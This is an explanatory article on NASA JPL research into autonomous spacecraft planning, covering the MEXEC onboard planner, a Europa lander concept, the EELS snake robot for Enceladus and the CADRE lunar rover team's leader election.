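# NASA JPL research on autonomous spacecraft for ocean worlds and deep space

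## Why distant spacecraft must make decisions, and how an onboard planner works

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs under a NASA contract, designs and operates robotic spacecraft. Some of its research is on spacecraft that choose some of their own actions, because people on Earth are too far away, or out of contact for too long, to direct every step. Much of this work is meant for ocean worlds, which are bodies with liquid water, often beneath an ice crust, such as Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. No spacecraft has landed on either moon. In *Towards Autonomous Surface Missions on Ocean Worlds*, Dalal and Nayar (2024) expect that the first robots there will have to act largely alone because of communication lags and blackouts, harsh surfaces and limited batteries.

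### Command sequences and safe mode

Most spacecraft run on command sequences, which are lists of commands, written on Earth, that fix what the spacecraft does and when. Each command starts at a set clock time or at a set interval after the one before it. Troesch, Mirza and colleagues (2020), in *MEXEC*, note that such a list doesn't record why a command is there or why it comes at that moment. Suppose a sequence turns on a motor heater at 10:00 and starts a drive at 10:40. Nothing aboard links the heating to the drive, so if the drive becomes impossible, the heater runs anyway. Some sequences contain if-statements and loops. Those of the Spitzer Space Telescope could also add observations from a prepared list when time allowed, but the telescope never forecast the effects of a change or drew up a new schedule.

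Since the times are fixed in advance, whoever writes the sequence has to estimate how long each activity will take, and it is safer to estimate high. In *Enabling Autonomous Rover Science Through Dynamic Planning and Scheduling*, Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2005) reported that operators of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity overestimated driving times so that the rover would be sure to arrive by the end of the day. A rover that made good progress then sat idle. Overestimates persisted with the later Curiosity rover, whose activities took 28% less time than allotted on average, according to a study cited by Parjan and Gaines in *In OBP We Trust*.

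Margins cover ordinary surprises. For other problems, a spacecraft relies on fault protection, software that detects trouble and tries a few prepared remedies, such as switching to a backup sensor. If those fail, the spacecraft enters safe mode, in which it stops normal work and usually waits for help from Earth. According to Estlin and colleagues, a Mars rover's wait lasts hours and sometimes days.

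Safe mode is a sensible default because a spacecraft that attempts nothing risky will probably survive until somebody has looked at the data. But Troesch and colleagues note that it can block later tasks that would have been safe to carry out. Some observations also cannot wait. JPL first built the planning software MEXEC (Multi-mission Executive) as a prototype for Europa Clipper, a spacecraft designed to fly past Europa many times. The concern was that radiation near Jupiter would reset the computer during a flyby, when a pause would mean losing scientific observations.

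### Automation and autonomy

NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability of a system to "achieve goals while operating independently of external control". In briefing slides, NASA (2018) described automation as operation that is not "self-directed" and that needs command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions. By these definitions, a spacecraft that runs a sequence for days without human control is not necessarily autonomous. If a drive takes longer than predicted, an automated rover continues down its list or stops, while an autonomous rover can use its goals, remaining time and battery level to decide to drop a minor task and save a major one.

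According to the taxonomy, autonomy often builds on automation. JPL's planners fit that description because they output a timed schedule of commands, much like a sequence. Unlike a sequence, the schedule was produced recently by software on the spacecraft, which can produce another. The taxonomy also separates autonomy from artificial intelligence, which an autonomous system may or may not use.

A spacecraft that acts independently still follows instructions. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), a white paper from JPL and seven other institutions, describes systems that act on their own decisions "as directed by mission teams". In the systems described here, people choose the goals, rank them and set the limits. The software decides the timing and what to drop when not everything fits.

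### Distance, blackouts and a short life

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, roughly 33 to 54 minutes to reach Jupiter, and roughly 66 to 92 minutes to reach Saturn, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. A person can steer a lunar rover almost live, so autonomy on the Moon serves other purposes, such as letting JPL's CADRE rovers coordinate with one another. At Jupiter, a signal's round trip takes between one and two hours, not counting the time people need to decide on a reply. The spacecraft sends data, people decide what it should do, and they send back new commands. Engineers call this exchange a ground-in-the-loop cycle.

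A mission that isn't in a hurry could work with a delay of an hour or two, since Mars rovers already work from instructions that arrive about once a day. Europa is harder because a lander there would also regularly lose contact with Earth. The moon takes 85.2 hours to circle Jupiter and keeps the same face toward the planet, so from any one landing site Earth is below the horizon for about half of each orbit. *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander* (Russino, Wang and colleagues) puts the blackout at more than 42 hours in every 84.

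The surface is also unknown at the scale of a lander, so nobody can predict how long a trench will take to dig or how much energy the digging will use. The lander in JPL's concept would carry a battery it could not recharge, and radiation would wear out its electronics. In *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander*, Chien, de la Croix and colleagues (2022) assumed the lander would last about 30 days, while a later account of the concept allows several months.

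A lander that lasts 30 days on Europa is there for about eight and a half orbits, which give it eight or nine periods of contact with Earth. If it halts just after Earth sets, it waits some 42 hours for help, about 6% of its life, and draws on its battery the whole time. If the lander lasted three months, the same halt would take up about 2%. The case for onboard decisions at Europa therefore depends more on how long the hardware lasts than on the time signals take to travel.

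### What a flight computer can run

Charged particles can corrupt a computer's memory or reset its processor, so missions fly chips built to tolerate radiation, which are much slower than commercial ones. The Mars rover Perseverance, which has used an onboard planner since October 2023, has a RAD750 processor that runs at 133 MHz and, according to Parjan and Gaines, executes 266 million instructions per second. Russino and colleagues compare this class of chip with a 2016 Intel Core i7, a consumer processor that executed over 300 billion instructions per second, more than a thousand times as many. The planner also has to share the RAD750 with the rest of the flight software, so an ordinary laptop has several thousand times the computing power available to the planner. The Europa lander concept assumes much more computing power than Perseverance has, though probably far less than engineers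 can use on Earth.

These limits shape the software. When JPL flew MEXEC on ASTERIA, a small satellite in Earth orbit, the program had to fit into 2 megabytes of memory, which limited it to 100 tasks. ASTERIA's ordinary sequences could run to thousands of commands, so Troesch and colleagues let a single task start a whole ordinary sequence. Planning was also slow on Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite whose onboard software replanned its observations between 2004 and 2017. A new plan took tens of minutes, according to Chien and colleagues.

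### Task networks, planner and executive

Operators give MEXEC a task network instead of a sequence. A task network is a set of possible tasks, each with a command, a priority, an expected duration, constraints, and expected effects on the spacecraft, called impacts. Constraints are conditions that must hold before the task starts, while it runs, or when it ends. Impacts include how much power the task will draw. In the heater example, the drive would have the constraint that the motor be warm and the heating task would have the impact of warming it, which would give the onboard planner the link between heating and driving that the sequence lacked.

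The planner decides which tasks to do and when. The executive starts the tasks, monitors their progress and reports success or failure. The timeline library keeps a forecast for each resource or state, such as the battery charge from now until the end of the plan. When the planner tries placing a task at a given time, the library adds the task's impacts to the forecasts and checks whether any value leaves the range that some task requires.

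Shortly before a task is due, the planner hands it to the executive and no longer changes it. The commit window is the period just ahead in which tasks are handed over. It must be at least as long as the interval between planning cycles, which must exceed the longest time a cycle could take to compute. A slow processor therefore makes the spacecraft slower to respond, because the planner must decide on the next actions further in advance.

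JPL has used MEXEC in its Europa lander prototype and in CADRE. Perseverance's planner is a separate, more specialized program that shares MEXEC's timeline library.

### One planning cycle, step by step

The details differ from mission to mission. Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025), in *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, set out a scheduling method simple enough to follow by hand. Together with the execution that follows, it goes like this:

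1. The planner clears the schedule of every task that it has not yet handed to the executive, and reads the current state: battery charge, temperatures, which tasks have finished.
2. It takes the highest-priority task that it has not yet considered.
3. It predicts the task's effect on each resource, counting the tasks already in the schedule.
4. If all constraints hold, it places the task as close as possible to the preferred start time. If no valid time exists, it rejects the task. Then it returns to step 2 until it has considered every task.
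5. The executive checks each task's constraints again, this time against live measurements. It delays the task if a starting condition does not yet hold, and stops the task if a condition fails partway through.
6. The software compares the outcome with the prediction.
7. If the difference is large enough to matter, the planner starts again from step 1.

Small differences may not require a new plan. In the lander prototype that Chien and colleagues describe, the executive can delay a task's start or retry a failed task by itself, which takes much less computing than replanning.

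For the battery, the test in step 4 comes down to one inequality:

C − U ≥ F

Here C is the current charge, U is the predicted use of the tasks already placed plus the one under consideration, and F is the floor, the lowest charge that operators allow. Rabideau and colleagues give 20% as an example. They predict use linearly from power, time and battery capacity, so a task that draws 50 watts for two hours from a 1,000-watt-hour battery uses 10 percentage points of charge. If the battery only drains, the planner needs to check only the end of the plan. Solar panels can also raise the charge, so with them the planner has to add the expected recharge and apply the test at every moment of the plan.

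The following numbers are an invented illustration. A lander has 60% charge and a floor of 20%, and three tasks are waiting.

| Task, in priority order | Predicted use (points) | Charge left if placed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a sample | 25 | 35% | Placed |
| Send the data | 10 | 25% | Placed |
| Photograph a panorama | 15 | 10% | Rejected |

The lander takes its sample, but the ice is softer than expected and the work uses only 15 percentage points of charge. The battery is now at 45% instead of the predicted 35%, and the planner runs again from the measured value. Sending the data would leave 35%, and taking the panorama would then leave 20%, which is exactly the floor, so the planner adds the panorama. A fixed sequence based on the original estimate would have left the extra charge unused.

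Replanning helps less when a task overruns. If sampling had used 35 points, the battery would be at 25%, and sending the data would take it to 15%. The planner would have to reject the transmission, leaving the lander with results it could not send. Operators can guard against this with a constraint that applies while the task runs. If sampling requires at least 30% charge throughout, the executive stops the work at 30%, which leaves the 10 points needed for the transmission.

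### What a greedy planner gains and loses

Computer scientists call this way of scheduling greedy. The planner takes the top-ranked task, fixes its place and does not reconsider it, which makes planning fast. With 20 candidate tasks, a greedy planner makes 20 decisions about what to include, while a planner that examined every possible selection would face 2²⁰, a little over a million, before considering the order of the tasks. Parjan and Gaines give speed as the reason for using a greedy planner on Perseverance, where a planner that uses less computing time leaves more of the processor for other software.

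One drawback of the greedy planner is that it can collect less science than the battery allows. In another invented case, the battery has 40 points available above the floor. Drilling ranks first, needs 30 points and is worth 5 units of science. Two surveys need 20 points each and are worth 4 units each. The planner schedules the drilling, which leaves too little charge for either survey, and collects 5 units. Skipping the drilling would have left enough for both surveys, worth 8 units. The planner has done what the scientists asked if they want the drilling ahead of anything below it on the list, but it has chosen badly if the ranking was only a rough stand-in for value.

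A greedy planner can also leave out a task even when all the tasks could fit. Suppose a panorama can happen at any time in the afternoon, but its preferred time is three o'clock, and a lower-ranked radio session can happen only at three. The planner gives the panorama that slot and drops the session, although moving the panorama by an hour would have made room for both. JPL (2022) acknowledges in slides on Perseverance's planner that it gives up completeness in exchange for much less computation. That planner avoids the conflict in this example by placing communication windows before any other activity. Operators on Earth can recover some of the remaining loss by running the same scheduler in simulation and changing the priorities until all the tasks they want fit.

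The commitment lasts only for a single run. At the next replanning, the planner removes from the schedule every task that the executive has not yet received and chooses again which tasks to include. This is how the panorama got back into the lander's plan. But the lander cannot recharge its battery, so it cannot recover energy used on a poor early choice. MEXEC accepts different scheduling methods, and for the Europa lander, Russino and colleagues gave it one that compares many alternative plans, up to a set limit, before choosing one.

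## Robots that plan, sample and move on Europa and Enceladus

### Planning the Europa lander's mission

The lander in JPL's concept would dig at least 10 cm into Europa's ice, below the layers that radiation has sterilized. It would collect material there, examine it for signs of life and send the results to Earth. Between samples it would record quakes and photograph its surroundings.

JPL's engineers wrote two reference missions for the planning software. In the basic one, the lander digs at one site, takes three samples and reports the results, with no help from Earth. In the fuller one, it can dig at several sites and take up to three samples at each, but must leave a site as soon as a sample shows no biosignature. At first it also has to stop at checkpoints and wait for operators to release it. Once they trust its choices, they can remove the checkpoints.

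The engineers specify these missions for MEXEC as a hierarchical task network, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. "Sample site 1" is a large task that the lander cannot carry out directly, so the planner has to pick one of several recipes that people have written for it. One recipe is to dig at the site, collect ice from target A, analyze it and transmit the raw data. Another, usable once the trench exists, skips the digging, takes ice from target B and transmits compressed data.

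Each plan also needs a score. Utility is a number for how much a result is worth, and the lander earns nearly all of it only when data reach Earth. The planner starts from an empty plan and adds one recipe at a time, checking that the tasks fit and that the battery can supply them. Russino and colleagues have it try the most promising additions first, using this score:

h = U(P) + u(T) / c(T)

U(P) is the utility of the plan so far, u(T) is the utility of the recipe under consideration, and c(T) is its energy cost. After a set number of trials, the planner picks the plan with the highest total utility and breaks ties by choosing the one that uses less energy.

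In *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues describe a planner that compares plans on several scores in a fixed order: compliance with mission rules, then the analysis of samples, then the images taken along the way. The planner uses the next score only if two plans tie on the previous one. If two plans comply equally well with the rules, one with a single sample therefore beats one with no samples and any number of quake recordings. If the planner simply added the scores together, enough quake recordings would outscore a sample, which could produce a plan scientists don't want.

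The fixed order guarantees that the lander will attempt what scientists ranked highest, but it can waste energy. The lander will pursue a sample that has almost no chance of containing a biosignature, even when the same energy would be enough for many useful recordings. Wagner and colleagues accept that a planner that weighed those chances might return more science.

### Four responses to failure

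Wang, Russino and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization*, used simulation to measure the value of onboard decisions. They compared four strategies that start with a plan from the same search but differ in what happens when a task fails. Russino and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the basic mission.

| Strategy | Response to a failed task | Expected waits for Earth per 100 tasks |
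|---|---|---|
| Static plan | The mission ends | None |
| Static plan with help from the ground | Wait for Earth | 10 |
| Flexible execution | Delay or retry the task, then wait for Earth if that fails | 7 |
| Flexible execution with replanning | Delay or retry, then make a new plan, then wait for Earth | 2.8 |

The last column follows from the failure rates the engineers assumed. They gave each task an independent 10% chance of failing. They assumed that flexible execution would resolve 30% of failures, replanning would resolve 60% of the remainder, and people on Earth could always fix the rest. They also varied each task's energy use randomly around its predicted value, with a standard deviation of 10%.

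With a 10% failure rate, a static plan completes nine tasks on average before the first failure ends it. If the first result takes five tasks (dig, collect, transfer, analyze, transmit), the lander has only a 59% chance of sending anything home. The other strategies survive failures but pay for them in energy. For the strategy that always waits for Earth, the expected utility is:

U = u × (b − p × n × c)

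Here u is the average utility per unit of energy, b is the battery's energy, p is the chance that a task fails, n is the number of tasks, and c is the energy lost in each wait. Flexible execution reduces the number of waits. Replanning reduces it further, though each new plan uses some energy, less than a wait does.

The measure of success, total utility averaged over 50 simulated missions, rose with each added ability, from the static plan up to flexible execution with replanning, as the formulas had predicted. Both papers show the averages only in charts, without stating the numbers.

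The engineers then made every task use 10% more energy than predicted, on average. The strategy that waits for Earth scored about the same as before, while the replanning strategy's score fell more. When tasks used 10% less energy, waiting for Earth improved considerably. This is because a little extra energy adds a lot of utility if it lets the lander finish and transmit one more sample, but almost none otherwise. When energy ran short, the replanning lander could at least switch to tasks that used little energy, such as panoramas.

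Part of replanning's lead comes from how the engineers set up the test. The simulated lander could discover during the mission that a target was worth more than expected, but only the replanning strategy could act on such discoveries. A real lander might well make them, but nobody knows how often. The test also favors the strategies that rely on Earth, because it assumes that operators can fix every fault, which real operators could not do.

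The simulation also penalizes every wait equally. On Europa, a one-hour delay might do no harm, or it might push a transmission past Earthset and hold it up for 42 hours. Wang and colleagues point out that failures would not be independent if a bad dig damaged the arm. The order of the four strategies is plausible, but the size of the gaps between them would depend on conditions at Europa that nobody has measured.

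### Twelve simulated missions

Wagner and colleagues tested the fuller mission in the Europa Lander Autonomy Prototype, software that simulates the lander's battery, heating, instruments, radio and arm. They ran it with MEXEC and with TRACE, a simpler JPL executive. TRACE follows a flowchart that people draw up on Earth and doesn't forecast the battery level or anything else. Its advantage is that people can read the flowchart. According to Chien and colleagues, engineers can also translate it for a model checker, a program that searches for ways the mission could get stuck or break a requirement.

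Simulating one 30-day mission took more than 24 hours, so the engineers picked 12 likely scenarios instead of varying the conditions systematically. These included the failure of several battery packs on landing, colder surroundings, a sudden drop in the radio's data rate and new orders from Earth. The engineers judged each run against a list of requirements. For example, the lander had to dig at sites in order of estimated value, sample only while Earth was in view, and stop other work in time to transmit its remaining data. Both systems met most of the requirements.

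With TRACE in control, the number of samples depended heavily on the scenario:

| Scenario | Samples collected |
|---|---|
| Baseline: every sample has a biosignature | 6 |
| No sample has a biosignature | 9 |
| Instruments produce more data that must reach Earth by the end | 4 |
| Low battery at the start, sudden battery loss, or slow radio | 2 to 3 |

The lander collected the most samples when it found nothing, because negative results produce little data to send and so leave more energy for digging. In the baseline mission, it sent 7,167 megabits to Earth. It switched to transmitting only after 79.5% of the mission, with 34.2% of its charge left. Communication used about two-thirds of all the energy, with 47.7% going to sending data and 18.8% to listening for messages from Earth.

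That result matters for the design of the task network. MEXEC's recipes pair each sample with its own transmission, so the lander never plans to collect ice without reporting on it. Russino and colleagues justify this by saying that digging and sampling use most of the energy, but they note that it may be a poor choice where sampling uses little energy and communication uses a lot. The baseline mission looks more like that case. A planner that could schedule several samples and decide afterwards which results to send might do better there.

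TRACE sometimes started a data-heavy activity just before the final transmissions, leaving the lander without enough energy to send everything. MEXEC once stopped its science too early because its energy estimate was too cautious. After sending all its data, it detected charge left in the battery and resumed collecting data, although nobody had explicitly programmed it to. With either system, a task that ran long could make the lander miss a scheduled message from Earth.

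MEXEC was also harder to understand. The engineers could not always tell why it had chosen an action, or how changing a utility value would affect the rest of the mission. Russino and colleagues found that some of the utilities and transmission rules in the software did not match what the team had intended. Such mistakes are hard to spot because a planner with the wrong utilities still produces a valid schedule.

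In two scenarios people on Earth intervened, once to change the order of the sites and once to replace the whole plan. The lander collected fewer samples in both, probably because it had to wait for instructions. Wagner and colleagues conclude that operators should rarely override the software. The runs show that waiting reduces the number of samples the lander can collect, but they don't show whether operators or the software make better choices, because the engineers scripted the interventions in advance. Real operators would step in when they noticed something the software had missed.

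The Europa lander remains a concept. It had passed a second design review by 2021, according to *Towards Automated Sample Collection and Return in Extreme Underwater Environments* (2021), and JPL (2022) described work on the autonomy prototype as complete in a conference poster. The US National Academies' plan for planetary science in 2023–2032 prioritized a Uranus orbiter, then an Enceladus mission, and did not recommend a Europa lander as the next large mission.

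### From images to a scoop of ice

The planner decides when to take a sample and from which site, and a separate program, Sampling Autonomy for the Europa Lander (SAEL), moves the arm. The planner sends SAEL a command such as "collect sample" and receives the outcome and the time and energy used. In simulation, MEXEC used those measurements from the first sample to correct its predictions for later samples at the same site.

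People specify the depth of the trench, the number of samples and the limits on energy. The software then works through these steps:

1. The lander photographs the area within reach of its arm. Stereo images, which are pairs taken from slightly different positions, give the shape of the surface.
2. The software looks for places where the arm can dig and ranks them by their estimated scientific value.
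3. SAEL plans the motion of the tool and adjusts it as the digging proceeds.
4. The lander photographs the trench, and the software chooses a spot inside it.
5. The arm scoops up ice and carries it to the instruments.

Digging is the least predictable step. JPL's engineers drew branches in TRACE's flowchart for when a trench's sides slump, a drill sticks or a dig makes too little progress. The executive can also abandon a dig that uses too much energy or would run past the end of a communication period.

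In summer 2022, after a rehearsal in June, the team took a prototype lander with a working arm to the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. JPL dates the sampling to July, while Wagner and colleagues place the demonstration in August. The lander chose a site, drilled 10 cm into the ice and scooped up 100 grams of material from below the surface, with TRACE in command and SAEL moving the arm. The team used TRACE in 58 sampling tests on the glacier. Wagner and colleagues do not divide these into successes and failures or count the times that people stepped in, so the total does not show how reliable the system was.

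The glacier tests showed how natural ice behaves under a drill, while the mission simulations relied on assumptions about it. But glacier ice in an Alaskan summer is close to melting, while Europa's surface is at about 100 kelvin (−173 °C), and ice that cold is much harder. Europa's gravity is also only about an eighth of Earth's, so the lander would have less weight to hold it down while the arm pushed. The tests did not involve MEXEC's search, so the more ambitious of the two planning systems had still commanded the Europa lander only in simulation.

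Engineers can study some of these differences in the laboratory. The Ocean Worlds Lander Autonomy Testbed (OWLAT) is a physical lander mock-up with an arm and sampling tools that reproduces the effects of low gravity. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a separate autonomy system that ran the whole sampling job on OWLAT, from choosing a site to dropping the sample into an instrument, while its developers deliberately introduced faults. OceanWATERS is a software simulator that models the lander and the terrain expected on Europa. Researchers can replace its built-in autonomy software with their own, including JPL's prototype. Tests are easy to repeat many times in the simulator, while OWLAT includes the friction and misalignment of real machinery.

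### Moving on Enceladus

A lander can sample only the places its arm can reach. A robot that can travel would be useful on Enceladus, where jets of vapor and ice erupt from cracks near the south pole. The jets probably come from the ocean below, so a robot that climbed down one of these vents might reach ocean water without drilling through kilometers of ice.

JPL built a snake-like robot called EELS (Exobiology Extant Life Surveyor) to study that idea. The first full prototype is about 4 meters long, weighs about 100 kilograms and has ten similar segments. Each segment carries a rotating screw that grips ice or pushes through snow, and the joints let the body bend around obstacles or press against the walls of a shaft. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, cites a 2024 article in *Science Robotics* by Vaquero, Daddi and colleagues on the robot and its planning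 software.

People give EELS a destination, and its autonomy software, NEO, chooses the route and how to move, such as driving forward on the screws or winding sideways. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply a three-dimensional map. The map is incomplete, and it can show the shape of a slope but not whether the ice will hold, so the software has to account for how likely a movement is to go wrong as well as how long it takes.

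Small risks matter because they accumulate along a route. In an invented example, each stretch of a fast route has a 5% chance of trapping the robot, and each stretch of a slow route has a 1% chance. After ten stretches, the robot has about a 60% chance of still being free on the fast route and about 90% on the slow one. Since nobody could rescue a robot on Enceladus, the slow route would usually be worth the extra time and energy.

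Spray in a vent could also blind the cameras and lidar. EELS can still feel its way along a surface for a while by sensing the angles of its joints and the forces on them. This could help it reach safety or finish a short movement, but it is poorly suited to exploring because the robot can't detect hazards before touching them.

JPL has driven EELS on sand, snow and ice, including an indoor rink. On the Athabasca Glacier in Canada, engineers lowered the robot's sensor head into a moulin, a vertical shaft cut by meltwater. Vaquero and colleagues tested the robot's movement in the field and its planning in simulated scenarios. The descent into an erupting vent is still a proposal. Gas would push the robot upward, and gravity on Enceladus is only about 1% of Earth's, so the robot would have to brace itself against the walls to stay in place. EELS is a research prototype, and no space agency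 has approved a mission to carry it.

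## How the CADRE lunar rovers divide decisions among themselves

JPL's CADRE project (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is meant to show that several robots can plan and work as a team, whereas the Europa lander and EELS would each work alone. Three small rovers and a base station will ride to the Moon on a commercial lander and work near Reiner Gamma, a region known for swirls of light and dark soil. According to the mission page, JPL's *CADRE*, they will operate during the daylight hours of a single lunar day, about 14 Earth days.

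The rovers are identical. Each measures about 75 by 50 by 20 cm with its solar panels open and weighs less than 10 kg (Saboia, Rossi and colleagues, 2024, *CADRE MoonDB*). Each carries a Snapdragon 821, a smartphone chip far faster than Perseverance's processor. The base station has similar computing power but stays on the lander, which supplies its electricity and link to Earth.

### Why a team on the Moon needs autonomy

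A person on Earth could steer one lunar rover almost in real time, but directing three that have to move together is much harder. Rabideau and colleagues argue that command sequences scale poorly to teams because radio links between robots are limited, power and temperature differ between robots, and a robot may stop participating temporarily or permanently. If each rover could be driving, cooling down or recharging, a team of three would have 27 possible combinations, and a sequence would need a prepared response to each.

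Autonomy should also reduce how often the rovers have to "phone home" for instructions, as project manager Matthew Frost puts it in NASA's *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration*. CADRE is a technology demonstration, meant partly to prepare the software for later teams of robots, including some in places where nobody could steer them in real time.

### Exploring a region and driving in formation

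In the exploration experiment, operators send the boundary of a region, and the rovers have to classify all the ground they can reach as passable or an obstacle. Images from orbit are little help because each pixel covers about a meter, more than the length of a rover. The software divides the unknown ground into one part per rover. Each rover repeatedly drives to a frontier, a place where mapped, passable ground meets unmapped ground. From time to time, the software merges the rovers' maps and divides up the ground still unmapped.

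Rossi and de la Croix (2024), in *Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE)*, compare this approach with a central planner that would pick every rover's destinations. The central planner could come closer to the best possible routes, but it would need the rovers to send more data more often, and people would find its choices harder to interpret.

Merging the maps is complicated because a rover can't tell other rovers from rocks, so it records them as obstacles. Faulty position estimates can also add obstacles that don't exist. Saboia and colleagues therefore let a newer observation replace an older one only if its resolution is at least as high, so that a distant view of clear ground doesn't erase an obstacle that a rover saw from close up. They also mark any ground that a rover has driven over as passable.

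In the other experiment, the rovers drive in formation while using their ground-penetrating radars. A single radar gives a two-dimensional slice of the ground below its path, but several radars that pick up one another's signals can produce a three-dimensional picture. The distance between the radars determines the depth they measure, so the rovers must keep their spacing within a set tolerance.

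The rovers keep their spacing by following corridors that specify where each rover may be at each moment. Suppose two rovers should stay 5 meters apart, give or take 1 meter. If each stays within half a meter of its planned position, the distance between them can change by at most 1 meter, so neither needs to track the other's position. If a rover can't stay in its corridor, perhaps because of an unmapped rock, all the rovers must stop and wait for new corridors. The rovers could instead correct their spacing continuously, which would take less computing but require constant communication.

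### Who decides what

| Decision-maker | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Operators on Earth | The region to explore; the destination, formation and tolerance for a radar drive; which rovers take part |
| The leader, one of the four machines | Which tasks to do and when; each rover's part of the region or corridor |
| Each machine | Whether its own task can start or continue; its route within its part of the region or corridor |
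| A hardware timer | When all the machines shut down and restart |

The leader runs MEXEC's greedy planner for the whole team, and each machine runs its own executive.

The leader cannot drop a rover from a formation. If operators have included all three rovers and one is not ready, the other two wait. Rabideau and colleagues wrote alternative versions of the drive for smaller groups, but the version for rovers 2 and 3 can run only if operators have excluded rover 1. Waiting can waste time when a rover is in trouble, but this design lets people decide whether a radar survey with two rovers is worth doing.

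The timer runs on a separate chip that the autonomy software doesn't control. It shuts down every machine at 25 and 55 minutes past the hour, and the machines restart five minutes later, so a planning fault could keep the rovers running for at most 25 minutes at a stretch. Every drive also has to fit within those 25 minutes, including time to stop and save data.

### How the machines elect a leader

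JPL could have made one machine the permanent leader, but the team would have stopped working if that machine failed. Another option was for every robot to compute the whole team's plan and carry out its own part. NASA's Starling satellites have used this method in Earth orbit, where radio links are fairly predictable. All the robots need the same data, because otherwise they can compute conflicting plans. On the Moon, rocks and disturbed soil may block signals, and Saboia and colleagues found that the rovers' own motors interfere with their radios. A single leader with old data may produce a poor plan, but the team still has only one plan to follow.

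The software elects a leader every ten seconds, in two stages. First, the machines find an "appointer". Each machine starts as a group of one, and neighboring groups merge until only one remains. The machine at the root of that group becomes the appointer. It then collects a health score from every machine and names the healthiest, possibly itself, as leader.

Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Leader*, tested the election in a simulation of four machines, with scores that gave equal weight to battery charge and processor temperature:

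| Machine | Charge | Temperature | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25°C | 0.538 |
| 2 | 50% | 5°C | 0.643 |
| 3 | 100% | 25°C | 0.988 |
| 4 | 80% | 100°C | 0.554 |

Machine 3 led until the engineers disconnected it, and machine 2 took over. When only machines 1 and 4 were connected, machine 4 became the leader, although its processor was far above the CADRE rovers' 65°C operating limit. A weighted average lets a good battery offset a dangerous temperature. Rabideau and colleagues later described the rule as choosing the machine farthest from violating its power and temperature limits. That would avoid this problem if the software considers each limit separately.

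A change of leader interrupts the team's work, so the software favors the current leader unless conditions change a lot. It also names a "designated survivor", a machine that keeps a copy of the leader's information. Every ten seconds, each machine sends the leader and the survivor the data needed for planning, such as its battery charge and temperature. Maps are much larger, and the four machines share a radio network that may carry as little as one megabit per second, so the rovers send maps only while parked. The team loses the shared information only if the leader and the survivor both fail before the others can replace them.

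### A formation drive that stops early

The leader checks the plan once a second and hands over each task five seconds before it is due to start. The following example uses invented times, with the base station as leader and a battery floor of 20%.

1. At 10:00 the machines restart. They elect the base station, and the rovers send it their maps and positions.
2. At 10:04 the leader computes a corridor for each rover and schedules the three drives to start together. Five seconds before the start, it sends each rover its task.
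3. At 10:05 each rover checks its own battery and temperature and sets off. The software marks the drive as "coordinated", and each rover's task has the constraint that this mark stays in place.
4. At 10:14 rover 2 reaches 20% charge, earlier than predicted. Its executive declares the drive failed and stops the rover without waiting for permission. It then reports the failure to the leader.
5. The mark changes to "not coordinated". At its next check, the leader finds that rovers 1 and 3 are violating a constraint and sends each an order to abort.
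6. Rovers 1 and 3 stop, and the leader makes a new plan from the latest measurements. If the Sun is high, parking is enough to recharge rover 2. If the Sun is low, the leader has to put the rover into a low-power mode.
7. If rover 2 recovers in time, the leader computes new corridors and the drive resumes. Either way, the rovers must stop and save their data before the timer shuts them down at 10:25.

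If the leader had predicted the shortage, it could have scheduled an early stop before rover 2 reached the floor. The leader can miss a shortage because its forecasts are simple. For instance, they don't account for a rover's tilt, so a rover leaning away from the Sun charges more slowly than predicted.

Heat was harder to forecast because MEXEC can only represent change at a constant rate. Rabideau and colleagues simulated the rovers with the Sun at angles from 20° to 90° and found that the processor warms quickly for about two minutes and then more slowly. The engineers considered splitting tasks into parts to approximate this uneven warming, but concluded that replanning more often would work nearly as well. Around lunar noon a rover can drive for only a few minutes before it overheats, while power is the tighter limit near lunar dawn and dusk.

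### Changing the leader

Suppose rover 1 is the leader instead, and it gets hot during a drive. At the next election, the base station is in much better condition, so the appointer names it the new leader. Rover 1's planner immediately stops handing out tasks. Each machine drops the tasks it hasn't started, issues commands to end the running ones safely, waits for them to finish, and then sends the base station an acknowledgment. The base station starts planning only after every participating machine has acknowledged, so no rover is still working on the old leader's tasks when the new plan begins.

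Albee and colleagues had described a different handover, in which the old leader decides which running tasks to finish, based on their importance and the time they need. That could let a rover finish a nearly complete drive. But it requires the old leader to be functioning, whereas the later version also works if the old leader has failed. In the later version, the new leader needs no record of the unfinished tasks, because it plans again from the shared maps and current measurements.

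Rabideau and colleagues state that when the team loses its leader, it is idle for at most ten seconds before planning resumes. That figure probably covers only the election of a new leader, since the new leader also has to wait for running tasks to end.

If the radio network splits, each part elects its own leader. Two rovers that lost contact with the third could presumably keep exploring, because their exploration drives don't depend on one another. They probably couldn't start a formation drive, because the third rover would still be on the operators' list but unavailable.

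### Old data and late messages

When a message with a rover's measurements gets lost, the leader plans with older ones. It might schedule a drive based on a reading of 60% charge when the rover is really at 19%. The rover compares the task with its own sensor readings and rejects it, and the leader has to plan again. The rover also checks commands that arrive late in this way. Old data therefore delays the team but cannot make a rover start a drive that violates its own limits, provided that its sensors work and engineers set the limits correctly.

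A rover can't check the rest of the formation in the same way. In the example above, rovers 1 and 3 have no direct information about rover 2's battery, so they continue until the abort orders arrive. Rabideau and colleagues acknowledge that if those orders are late, the rovers may drive without coordination for some time. The radar readings from that period could be useless. The engineers cut each abort order down to a single task number to make it more likely to arrive promptly.

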